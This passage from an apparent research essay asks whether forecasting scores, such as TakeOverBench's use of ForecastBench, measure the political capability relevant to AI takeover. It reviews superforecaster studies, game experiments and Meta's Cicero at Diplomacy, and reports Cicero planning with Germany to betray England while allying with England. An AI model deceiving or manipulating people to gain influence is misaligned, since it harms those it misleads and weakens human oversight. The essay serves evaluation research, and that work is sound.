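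The entry tests covered reasoning, open-mindedness and knowledge of current affairs, but not persuasiveness, contacts or ambition. The data therefore cannot show whether the best forecasters had more of these last three than the worst.

The evidence on superforecasters' standing is mostly anecdotal. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* mentions a plumber, a mathematics professor and many computer programmers, and Tetlock and Gardner add engineers, lawyers, artists, a filmmaker and some retirees. Their main example is Bill Flack, a 55-year-old in Nebraska who used to work for the US Department of Agriculture. He had answered about 300 forecasting questions with excellent results, but they write that "No one bases decisions on Bill Flack's forecasts".

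Tetlock and Gardner contrast Flack with Thomas Friedman, a *New York Times* columnist whom presidents and chief executives consult. They can't say which of the two forecasts better, because nobody has rigorously tested Friedman's accuracy. Nobody seems to have measured superforecasters' influence either, beyond stories like Flack's. A study measuring it would be worth repeating every few years, because some superforecasters may have become more influential now that Good Judgment sells their predictions to governments.

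In one comparison, the more accurate forecasters had less access to power. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a claim that the project beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts by 25% or 30%, although the analysts had classified information. Intelligence analysts brief officials as part of their job, while the project's volunteers had no such audience. That difference probably reflects who gets hired and given security clearance more than it reflects political skill.

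### Professionals who try to change minds

Political consultants are paid to influence people, so they are a good group to test for predictive skill. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether consultants could tell which messages work. The study used 172 messages on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt, drawn from sources including voter guides and politicians' social media accounts.

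Researchers measured how persuasive individual political messages were in an experiment with 23,167 people. Some participants read messages on three issues while a control group read none, and then everyone gave their opinions (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024). The difference between the groups showed how far a message had moved people, which is close to Dahl's *M*. The researchers then asked 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict the effects.

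Practitioners and laypeople both did barely better than chance. Laypeople greatly overestimated the messages' effects, but once the researchers adjusted for this, practitioners were not meaningfully better. Experience and expertise in an issue made no real difference. Most of the practitioners (91%) said they were directly involved in developing messages, so asking the wrong staff does not explain their poor results.

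Influential people may still need to predict others. If most professionally written messages work about equally well, even an excellent judge of people would seem mediocre at predicting which work best. The experiment had 67,215 responses for 172 messages, an average of fewer than 400 each, so some of the measured differences between messages were probably due to chance. Consultants may also earn their fees by raising money or recruiting volunteers, while the wording of messages makes little difference.

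However, the result does count against the idea that people who work in political persuasion are unusually good at predicting how the public will respond. They can also do their work without this skill. Joshua Kalla, one of the researchers, recommends that campaigns test their messages in survey experiments, and some already do. A campaign that tests twenty messages can keep the best one without having to predict which it will be.

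Practitioners did better in a smaller study of messages that encouraged Americans to wear masks. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect Republicans and Democrats. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but every group overestimated the messages' effects. Expertise may help more with a narrow set of public-health messages than with the whole range of campaign issues.

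Some traits might help people both forecast and persuade. *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments* reports that intellectual humility, a readiness to accept that one may be wrong, is associated with more persuasive writing. This sounds similar to actively open-minded thinking, which had a correlation of 0.10 with accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. But even if they were the same trait, and it had a correlation of 0.5 with persuasiveness, it would create a correlation of only 0.05 between forecasting accuracy and persuasiveness.

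### Knowing who listens to whom

The best evidence for a positive link comes from a small firm that the organisational researcher David Krackhardt studied in 1990. He asked employees whom they went to for advice and whom they thought each colleague went to. He asked the same questions about friendships. Then he compared each employee's beliefs about these relationships with what the people involved reported.

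Measuring how accurately employees perceive their firm's advice network takes patience from all of them, because in a firm of 36 people each employee has to consider 1,260 possible advice relationships. Steve Borgatti, whose research centre did something similar at an espresso machine manufacturer, says in the University of Kentucky's *Do powerful people perceive their social networks more accurately* that it "isn't easy to get people to do".

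Krackhardt found that employees who saw the advice network more accurately had more power in the eyes of their colleagues. Accuracy about friendships had no such relation to power. If the powerful employees had simply been more perceptive about people in general, they should have been better at spotting friendships too, so the useful knowledge seems to have been specifically about who listens to whom.

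Krackhardt argues, as does *Interpersonal Networks in Organizations* (2008), that anyone planning a political move needs to know who is powerful, whether those people act together, which groups they represent and whom each of them can influence. A lobbyist who knows which legislators are wavering has this kind of knowledge.

The evidence is thin for such an important claim, because it comes from one small firm at one time and relies on colleagues' ratings of power rather than observed influence. Power could also produce accuracy, since people who give a lot of advice see who asks for it. Krackhardt argued that accurate knowledge is a source of power in addition to rank and position in the network, but a single survey cannot show whether the accuracy or the power came first. Teachers have presented the idea more firmly. The slides for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Power & Networks in Organizations*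 (2003) state as a rule that power "accrues to those who understand the network".

Managers can also get this knowledge without being good at observing people. Krackhardt and Hanson (1993), in *Informal Networks*, recommend mapping employees' relationships so that managers can use the real power in their organisations. An outsider with a good questionnaire might learn in a week what a perceptive employee had picked up over years.

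### Rulers who miscalculated

Rulers have far more influence than anyone in Krackhardt's firm, and many have lost it by misjudging other people. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined 270 episodes between 1800 and 2015 in which a country became more democratic, to find out whether rulers had chosen to share power or had lost it while trying to keep it.

Treisman counts a ruler's choice as a mistake if another feasible choice had a higher expected payoff, whether the ruler had wrong information or drew the wrong conclusion from correct information. By this definition, a gamble that was worth taking is not a mistake even if it fails. Across eight definitions of democratisation, rulers' mistakes probably or very probably contributed to the outcome in 67% to 85% of cases, averaging 74%.

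Many of these mistakes were bad forecasts. Rulers mishandled an election or referendum in an average of 22% of cases, often because they overestimated their popularity. Augusto Pinochet of Chile was so sure of winning a referendum on his rule that his team tried to make fraud impossible, and he lost. President Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua was writing his acceptance speech when the polls closed in the 1990 election, which he lost. General Leopoldo Galtieri of Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands after judging a British response "scarcely possible, indeed absolutely improbable". Britain responded and won, and Galtieri lost the presidency as a result.

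This supports the premise that a political actor needs some skill at foreseeing events. Forecasting tournaments include questions like whether Pinochet would win his referendum, and an accurate answer would have helped him greatly. But Pinochet had ruled for about 15 years when he misjudged his chances, and King Louis-Philippe of France had ruled for almost 18 when he refused the modest reforms that might have kept him in power. Evidently, a ruler can hold power for many years before badly needing an accurate forecast.

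Treisman studied only cases where democratisation happened and makes "no general causal claims". A 74% rate of serious mistakes among rulers who lost control would mean little if rulers who kept it made them just as often. Coders who know the outcome may also find it easier to see what the ruler should have done. A research assistant independently coded 14 of the episodes and agreed about which 12 involved mistakes, but the assistant used the same sources and also knew the outcomes.

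Powerful people may also find it harder than others to forecast accurately. Treisman points out that polls mislead when people are afraid to answer honestly. Ortega's polls had given him a large lead. People who obey a dictator out of fear are also afraid to tell him what they will do when they get the chance. Treisman also suggests that hubris grows during a long time in office.

### Superforecasters who tried to persuade

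The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, asked accurate forecasters to change other people's minds about threats to humanity's survival, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

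Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, before the organisers merged the groups for a second round of debate (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

Longterm Wiki puts the experts' estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the superforecasters' at 9%, with the largest disagreement over AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. In Dahl's terms, each group's influence on the other was close to zero.

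The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed especially strongly about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds most. They expected one of the best candidates to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

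Persuasion is difficult under these conditions because nobody will know for decades who was right about 2100, and many of the experts had built careers around their views. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views because their forecasts were so unlikely to embarrass them. Superforecasters might find it easier to persuade an official who has no settled opinion and has to make a decision next month.

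Later results showed that the experts also had little reason to defer to the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the two groups had nearly identical accuracy on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the current trend, so a spreadsheet with no political ability could match a superforecaster on questions like these.

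Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and one did. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, such as the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk, so the results don't show which side is right about 2100.

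The two groups were equally accurate, so the tournament can't show whether a more accurate group would have been more persuasive. The organisers could still check whether individuals moved towards the teammates who later proved most accurate. Participants also predicted one another's forecasts, and Karger and colleagues report that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Knowing what an opponent believes helps with persuasion, so it would be interesting to see whether the participants who best predicted others' forecasts changed more minds.

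### Distant events and people nearby

Krackhardt's result is hard to compare with the others because the employees he studied were describing people they saw every day, not forecasting world events, and they could use what they knew. An employee who realises that the finance director always consults a particular engineer can go and talk to the engineer. But a superforecaster who correctly gives a 70% chance to a change of government in a country she has never visited may have no way to use her forecast except to bet on it.

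Someone can be good at judging the people around them and bad at judging people far away. Galtieri became president in 1981 by replacing another general, which presumably required sound judgement of his fellow officers. A few months later he badly misjudged the British government, and that mistake helped him lose power. A forecasting tournament would have tested only his judgement of the British.

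Tournaments could include questions about people the forecaster knows, but the scores would be hard to compare because each participant would need different questions and could influence the outcomes. Organisers of ordinary tournaments avoid both problems by asking everyone about the same distant events, but this leaves out much of the knowledge that politicians use.

### Who enters tournaments

Even a perfect measure of influence might reveal little about the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, because hardly any of them were probably powerful. A cabinet minister is unlikely to spend two hours on psychological tests and then answer at least 25 questions for $150. She would also have a reason not to answer honestly, because saying publicly that her own bill had only a 40% chance of passing could scare off legislators whose votes she needed.

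When a group contains little variation in influence, its correlation with anything else shrinks. Let *r* be the correlation between accuracy and influence in the whole population, and let *u* be the spread of influence among participants divided by its spread in the population. If the relation is a straight line with the same amount of scatter everywhere, the correlation among participants will be

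*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If the true correlation is 0.5 and influence varies only a fifth as much among volunteers as among people in general, the correlation among volunteers is 0.11. Researchers who found that figure might conclude that forecasting has almost nothing to do with influence, even though the connection is quite strong in the general population.

Selection can also create a negative correlation between unrelated qualities, which is another reason to be careful with Tetlock's result about fame. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 aspiring political commentators, half are accurate, half are entertaining, and the two qualities are unrelated, so 250 people have both and 250 have neither. If employers reject only those with neither, 750 get jobs. Half of the 500 entertaining commentators are accurate, but all 250 of the dull ones are, because employers rejected everyone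 who was both dull and inaccurate. A researcher who studied only professional commentators would find that the entertaining ones were less accurate on average, although being entertaining does not make anyone a worse forecaster.

We don't know how large either effect is in the real studies. A better sample would include people with very different amounts of power in the same setting, such as staff from junior level to minister in several government departments. Researchers could privately ask them to forecast both world events and their colleagues' decisions, then follow their careers. If the accurate forecasters gained influence over the next ten years, that would also help to show whether accuracy or influence came first.

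### What parity with superforecasters implies

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, who include a plumber and a retired agricultural official. If forecasting skill were nearly enough for political influence, we might expect more superforecasters to have become powerful. This is some evidence against treating TakeOverBench's gauge as a measure of political capability, but it is weakened because we don't know how many superforecasters have tried to gain influence.

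Accurate forecasters' lack of power may reflect their circumstances more than their ability, so it is not a good reason to think that an AI system with the same score is harmless. Flack, a retired man in Nebraska, might have been a formidable adviser if a president had hired him. After testing an AI system, a government can put it to work in a ministry much more easily than it can recruit someone like him. The system may have other abilities that he lacks, but it may also lack ordinary social skills that he never had to use in a tournament, such as noticing when somebody is lying.

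Evaluators could measure political capability more directly by adapting Krackhardt's method. They could place an AI system in a simulated organisation, let it read and send messages, and then ask it who takes advice from whom. They could also record how often the organisation's other members adopted its proposals. If the systems that understood the organisation best also got the most proposals adopted, across many organisations and starting positions, that would be evidence of a link between political understanding and influence, which no forecasting tournament has yet provided.

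## Whether AI systems that predict opponents well also play well against them

Games let researchers test whether an AI system can use its predictions, which ForecastBench doesn't require it to do. In a game, the model has to choose a move against an opponent who may respond to it, hide his plans and try to predict the model's moves.

Suppose two parties have one day of campaigning left, and each can visit either the North or the South. The challenger gains seats only in a region that the governing party doesn't visit.

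| Seats the challenger gains | Governing party goes North | Governing party goes South |
|---|---|---|
| **Challenger goes North** | 0 | 10 |
| **Challenger goes South** | 4 | 0 |

The challenger correctly believes there is a 70% chance that the governing party will go North. She would gain an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3 seats by going North and 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 by going South, so she should go North, even though her opponent will probably be there too. She can't work this out from the forecast alone, because the best choice also depends on how many seats she could gain in each region.

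As with insurance and medical tests, a more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to a better choice. South becomes the better option once the probability passes 10/14, or about 71%. A challenger who estimates it at 75% therefore goes South and wins 0.2 fewer seats on average than by going North. A less accurate estimate of 50% would have led to the better choice, North.

The calculation also assumes that the 70% won't change. If the parties play repeatedly and the challenger always goes North, the governing party will notice and go there too. She can protect herself by going North at random in 4 out of 14 rounds, which gains her an average of 2.86 seats whatever the governing party does. Whether she should try for 3 seats or settle for the safe average of 2.86 depends on how well her opponent can predict her.

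She might also announce a tour of the South and hope the governing party believes her. If the announcement lowers the chance of meeting her opponent in the North to 50%, going North is worth 5 seats. This gain comes from influencing the opponent, which also makes her original forecast wrong.

### Predictions that models make but don't use

Some language models have failed to act on very easy predictions. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. When asked, Llama-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, but it chose its own moves almost evenly among the three options. A win scored 1 point and a loss −1, and the model averaged 0.97 points per round less than perfect play. Acting on its predictions would have reduced that gap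 to 0.05.

Versions of Llama-2 tuned for conversation predicted slightly less accurately than the untuned versions but seemed to play slightly better. The differences in play were small compared with the uncertainty, but ranking these models by predictive accuracy would probably not have ranked them by skill at the game.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied this belief–action gap, the difference between what an agent's beliefs imply it should do and what it does. The paper tested three newer models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, on three games with hidden information.

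| Game | What the player can't see | What the player chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated two-action game | How often the opponent plays each action | Action A or B |
| Generalized Kuhn Poker (three players, 20 cards) | The other players' cards | Whether to check, bet, call or fold |
| The Chameleon | Which player is the chameleon or, for the chameleon, the secret word | A one-word clue, then a vote |

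In the game The Chameleon, every player except the chameleon knows the secret word. Those players have to give clues that show they know the word without revealing it, while the chameleon tries to blend in.

A language model converts its prompt into long lists of numbers before it produces an answer. Sobotka and colleagues trained simple statistical models, called linear probes, to recover the hidden information from these numbers as they stood just before the model acted. They call what a probe recovers an internal belief, though this doesn't imply that the model believes things as a person does. They also asked each model directly what the hidden information was.

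The internal beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five comparisons. The exception was The Chameleon's secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method. To check that the probes weren't calculating the answers themselves, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the game record alone. It was nearly as good as the original probes at estimating how often the opponent played each action, but no better than chance on two quantities that required more calculation, so the language model had evidently done some of that calculation.

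The beliefs also responded less and less to new evidence as a game went on. In Llama 3.1, the opponent's first and latest moves were much easier to recover than those in the middle. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit these weaknesses by cooperating at first, cheating in the middle and cooperating again near the end.

For the two-action games, the researchers worked out what each model could have earned by acting on its internal belief. If *b*(*a*′) is the believed probability that the opponent plays *a*′, and *u*(*a*, *a*′) is the payoff from answering with *a*, the best action is the one with the highest value of

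Σ *b*(*a*′) *u*(*a*, *a*′).

Choosing this way would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of 1,000 games, for all three models. Each model assigns a probability to each action, so a game counts towards the 95% even if the model plays the better action 90% of the time, because always playing it would have a higher expected payoff. The 95% is therefore not the share of games in which the models picked the wrong action.

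Llama 3.1's play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play. Acting on its internal belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

Some of this loss had causes other than failing to use a belief about the opponent. In the sample game that Sobotka and colleagues print, action B gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so the player doesn't need a prediction. If the payoffs are random and independent, the player will have an action like this in half of all two-action games. The models also favoured the label A. They often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B.

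The researchers then changed the models' internal beliefs directly. In the two-action games, this moved the models' choices in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the beliefs into the prompt affected the models' choices more but didn't reliably raise their payoffs.

The opponents in the two-action games followed fixed probabilities. They did not respond to the model, hide anything or try to predict it, so the gap appeared even without the hardest parts of strategy. However, the models had to answer with a single letter without writing out any reasoning, so they may have performed worse than they would in normal use.

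### The smaller gap in frontier models

Developers don't let outsiders inspect the internal states of most leading models, so Sobotka and colleagues compared the actions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini with its stated beliefs. Acting on those beliefs would have raised the model's payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games.

Part of that rise occurred because the share of games in which a prediction matters goes from 50% with two actions to 89% with three. In half of two-action games with random payoffs, one action is best whatever the opponent does, but this is true of only a ninth of three-action games. The share in which GPT-5.4 mini lost out more than tripled, though, so the larger game also seems to have made it harder for the model to use its beliefs.

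GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could write out their reasoning first, stated more accurate beliefs and mostly lost the letter bias. The researchers did not report the same payoff comparison for these two models.

Reasoning seems to connect beliefs to actions. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied a small reasoning model in 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player gains by defecting in any one round, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In its reasoning, the model usually decided what kind of opponent it faced before it decided on a move, and it generally made better moves when its belief about the opponent was correct.

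The model sometimes played well without identifying its opponent correctly. Against an opponent that played at random, it made the correct identification only 26% of the time but gave the best move a probability of 87%, because defecting is a good response to many kinds of opponent. It did worse against tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. After a run of mutual defection, the model often classified its opponent as one that always defects, and it kept defecting in response. Tit-for-tat never defects first, so the model must have started the run of defection that led to this error. A forecaster who only watches events can't distort her own evidence in this way.

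Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, found that GPT-5.4 was better at using a belief about its opponent than at forming one. They tested it in a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places, against programs that predicted its choices. GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 66.7% of 54 decisions when it relied on its own estimate of the program's prediction. When the researchers gave it the program's prediction, the figure rose to 96.3%.

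If newer models lose mainly because they misjudge their opponents, prediction tests should be a better guide to how well they play. But the tests would need to measure how well a model predicts an opponent who is adapting to it, and no ForecastBench question does that.

### Better payoffs without better predictions

Models can also improve at a game without predicting their opponents well. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment with the inspection game. The model plays an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, and a program plays an employer who tries to anticipate the employee and chooses whether to inspect. In one condition, the researchers asked the models to predict the employer's choice before each move.

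| Model | Points per round | Points per round when predicting first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About the same as chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |

All three models earned far more when they predicted first, even though only GPT-4.1 predicted well. The extra step probably helped by making the models less predictable, since groups that switched between working and shirking more often tended to earn more. An evaluator who saw only the payoffs might have concluded that Gemini had learned to predict its opponent.

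GPT-5 earned 26.6 points per round without the extra step, about the same as the human participants. Sohail and colleagues report that in the other game, rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 adapted its reasoning to each opponent and outperformed humans.

Xie and colleagues also found better play without accurate forecasting when they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves. Its payoffs against a sophisticated opponent improved, but its forecasts of opponents' moves were still less accurate than always answering 50%. In a game with two actions and equal stakes, a forecast of 51% leads to the same move as a forecast of 99%, so a player can do well with very inaccurate probabilities.

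Asking a model for predictions first does not reliably improve its play. This helped GPT-5.4 when it was hiding, but lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by about 30 points per 50-round match against one simple opponent.

In theory, the gap should close with experience. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that agents which update their beliefs sensibly and learn to act on those beliefs will eventually reach an equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. But the result applies to games that repeat indefinitely, and a politician negotiating a coalition or planning a coup may get only one attempt.

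### Cicero, which planned with its predictions

Meta's Cicero, introduced in 2022, is the best example of an AI system that used predictions about people to play well. It played Diplomacy, in which seven players control European powers just before the First World War. The players negotiate in private and then all reveal their moves at once. They need allies to make much progress, but promises are not binding.

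Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a system that combines a language model with a separate planner. It works roughly as follows:

1. A model trained on human games predicts each player's moves from the board and the conversations so far.
2. The planner revises these predictions, assuming that players pursue their own interests but still play much as humans do, and chooses Cicero's move in response.
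3. The language model writes messages that fit the plan, including the moves that Cicero wants the recipient to make.
4. The replies change the predictions, and the planner runs again.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Cicero's results are strong evidence that good predictions can help a system play well against people. But Meta's engineers gave Cicero a planner that uses its predictions to choose actions. Llama-2 made nearly perfect predictions in rock-paper-scissors but had no such planner. The results therefore don't show that a general-purpose model with accurate forecasts will play well by itself, though a determined user could attach a planner to one.

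Cicero's success also owed less to negotiation than its score suggests. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen games between Cicero and humans. Cicero won nearly all of them, but it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the human players, who could reliably tell that it was an AI.

To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded players' intended moves before negotiations began. They counted it as persuasion if, for example, England suggested a move that wasn't in Germany's plan and Germany then made it. This only approximates Dahl's measure of influence, because Germany may have changed its plan for another reason.

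Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Some of the copies that could send messages were limited to random ones from old games. Compared with sending random messages, the best form of communication gained a player an estimated 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, and the true effect could have been zero. Playing as France rather than Russia gained a player 2.8. The experiment suggests that tactics and starting position mattered much more than negotiation, though copies of Cicero may respond to messages differently from humans.

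Cicero sometimes deceived people. *AI Deception* (2023) describes a game in which it planned with Germany to betray England, then made an alliance with England. This required some understanding of what England would believe, even if humans were better at such deception overall.

### Diplomacy after Cicero

In early 2025, most general-purpose language models could hardly play Diplomacy. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) gave models a minimal version with no opponents to negotiate with, and only OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o finished it.

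A few months later, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested general-purpose models on the full game, including negotiation. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a much smaller model. OpenAI's o3 stood out because it usually built a large military while staying on good terms with the other players. That looks more like political skill than tactical skill alone, but its opponents were weak and France is an easy country to play. The models also gave invalid orders 6–14% of the time, so their scores depended partly on their ability to follow the rules.

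Other Diplomacy studies examine moves and negotiation separately. *DipLLM* (2025) compares a specially trained language model with Cicero in games without negotiation, which tests their choice of moves but not persuasion. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) classifies the negotiating tactics in 4,000 human games and finds that they predict success both in the next turn and at the end of the game. Training made language models' negotiating tactics more like those of humans, but the researchers did not test whether the trained models won more often.

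Welfare Diplomacy, the test that TakeOverBench considered and rejected, rewards players for keeping fewer military units than their territory can support. Everyone can score well if nobody attacks, but a player who disarms is vulnerable. The test's makers found that language models achieved high total welfare but that other players could exploit them. A model might score well by making and keeping peace, so a high score would be a poor warning sign of dangerous political strategy. This seems a better reason to reject the test than its lack of realism.

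### Simulated coalitions and crises

In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) simulated a real political negotiation instead of the board game. They trained three copies of Google's Gemma 3 to argue for the three parties that formed a government after the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. A fourth agent acted as broker and drafted an agreement on each of 22 policy topics.

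The Coalition Influence Score measures how much of each party's manifesto survived in the simulated agreement. A party gets three points for each policy that reached the agreement intact, two for each policy that other parties weakened, and one for each policy merged with a rival's. The nationalist N-VA, the largest party, scored highest in all three simulations. Policies that the researchers could trace to a manifesto were also more likely to appear in the real coalition agreement than policies the models had invented.

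Despite its name, the score doesn't isolate influence. If all three parties already wanted a policy, the party credited with it would get points without having changed the outcome. The researchers also gave the N-VA much of its advantage by using its model as the broker and telling that model how much voting power each party had. When they tried a broker without party training, it favoured moderate parties. The three negotiators were copies of the same model, so the ranking is little evidence of which AI system negotiates better.

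In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) simulated the dispute over American attempts to acquire Greenland. Eight frontier models took the roles of the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games. The researchers measured how often the models escalated the conflict, and estimated from each model's choices how much weight it gave to self-interest, reciprocity, equality, respect for norms and keeping commitments.

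All eight models escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Prompts about international law and Greenland's right to self-determination reduced escalation sharply. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in 1.9% of games, and only three models achieved this. DeepSeek V3.2 did so most often, with a consistent five-round plan of dealing with Denmark rather than Greenland.

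The acquisitions are the study's closest measure of political success. The main scores measure the models' tendencies rather than their skill, since escalation may be a good or a bad strategy depending on a country's goals. Adl and Williams call their simulation a benchmark of "LLM geopolitical behavior", and Van Mulders and colleagues present theirs as a way to explore whether parties are compatible. Neither team claims that its results show how much influence an AI system would have on real politicians.

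Van Mulders and colleagues also mention an earlier system that predicted legislators' votes with 91.8% accuracy but did no bargaining. Researchers could combine vote prediction and bargaining in one system to test whether agents that predict votes well also get more of their policies into an agreement.

### Whether games are a better proxy than forecasts

Negotiation games test a wider range of political skills than forecasting questions do, because a player also has to choose a plan, make offers, win allies and respond to betrayal. Researchers can also separate skill from position by replaying a game with a different model in the same seat.

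Cicero shows that an AI system can win at Diplomacy while being less persuasive than its opponents, so a win rate would overstate its political skill. A better measure would be how often a model changes other players' plans in ways that help the model.

The choice of opponents matters just as much. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had humans and six older models play rock-paper-scissors against two programs with fixed rules. On average, the models finished 4.5 wins ahead of the first program and the humans 2.0 ahead, so a benchmark with only that program would have ranked the models above people. Against the second program, the humans finished an average of 6.4 wins ahead and the models 6.4 behind.

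TakeOverBench is right that nobody knows how well play in such games corresponds to real political decisions. Games fix the rules, the players and the aims in advance, so no player in Diplomacy can gain power by keeping an issue off the agenda. A player who breaks promises in an anonymous league also starts the next game with a clean reputation, unlike a party leader who works with the same colleagues for years.

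Nobody has shown that either forecasting scores or scores in negotiation games correspond to real influence. Without such evidence, a negotiation game against capable humans seems a better proxy than ForecastBench for the skill of getting other people to do things. ForecastBench better tests knowledge of the real world, which a political actor also needs and which Diplomacy hardly requires. A low game score is not very reassuring, because a model may lose through invalid orders or a bias towards the letter A, and its developers could fix such faults without improving its understanding of people.

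Researchers could first test the validity of these games on humans by having experienced legislators, union negotiators and diplomats play a simulated negotiation alongside equally intelligent people with no political experience. If the professionals did no better after learning the rules, the game would probably be measuring something other than political skill. The same participants could also answer forecasting questions, so that researchers could compare how well each score distinguishes the professionals from the others.

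## Whether AI persuasion depends on predicting people

Cicero beat human Diplomacy players who were more persuasive than it was. By contrast, chatbots that discuss politics with the public change people's minds more than expert humans do, but it isn't clear that they need to predict anyone to do so.

Suppose a canvasser visits a voter who has a 30% chance of supporting a new tax to pay for buses. A causal forecast for each argument would help him choose what to say, such as a 35% chance of support if he talks about traffic, 45% if he talks about her son's journey to school, and 20% if he talks about the climate. He could estimate these chances by asking about her life, or he could skip the forecasts and use whatever argument works best on most people.

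Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs and wishes. In a classic test, a child is told that Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and that somebody then moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for it. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that a child could answer correctly just by knowing that people look for things where they last saw them. They call this associative theory of mind, because it links cues to behaviour. Causal theory of mind is the understanding that Sally's belief makes her look in the basket.

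Planning theory of mind means using a model of another person's beliefs and wishes to choose an action that changes those beliefs and wishes. For example, somebody who wants a friend to go vegan might find out whether the friend cares about animals or the environment before choosing an argument. Forecasting questions are more like the Sally-Anne test, because the forecaster only has to predict what will happen without influencing it.

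### A target that volunteers nothing

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with a game called MindGames. A persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals, for instance on AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and cannot lie, while the target does not know four of them.

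By design, the target in each game starts out preferring one proposal, say C. It would choose B if it knew everything, but it chooses A, the persuader's favourite, if it learns two particular facts and not the ones that favour B. The persuader therefore has to work out which facts to reveal and which to withhold.

The target is a program that always picks the proposal that best fits its preferences, given the facts it has. It answers questions about those facts and preferences, but it gives no information unprompted and ignores rhetoric. The persuader can see the target's facts and preferences on the screen in the "revealed" version of the game, but has to ask about them in the "hidden" version. A persuader who disclosed six facts at random would win about 7.5% of the time.

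In the hidden version, 124 human participants won 29% of their games, 11 points more than OpenAI's o1-preview. The model's win rate was not significantly higher than 10%, the researchers' generous estimate of chance. In the revealed version, o1-preview won 78% and the humans won 22%.

The model mostly failed to find out what the target wanted. Once it knew, it could evidently choose the right facts, so its weakness was different from the belief–action gap, in which a model has a belief but doesn't act on it. Humans asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, and none of the language models did so in more than 23%. But the humans did no better with all the information on the screen, so many of them presumably couldn't work out which facts to disclose. Their individual results ranged from no wins to a win in every game.

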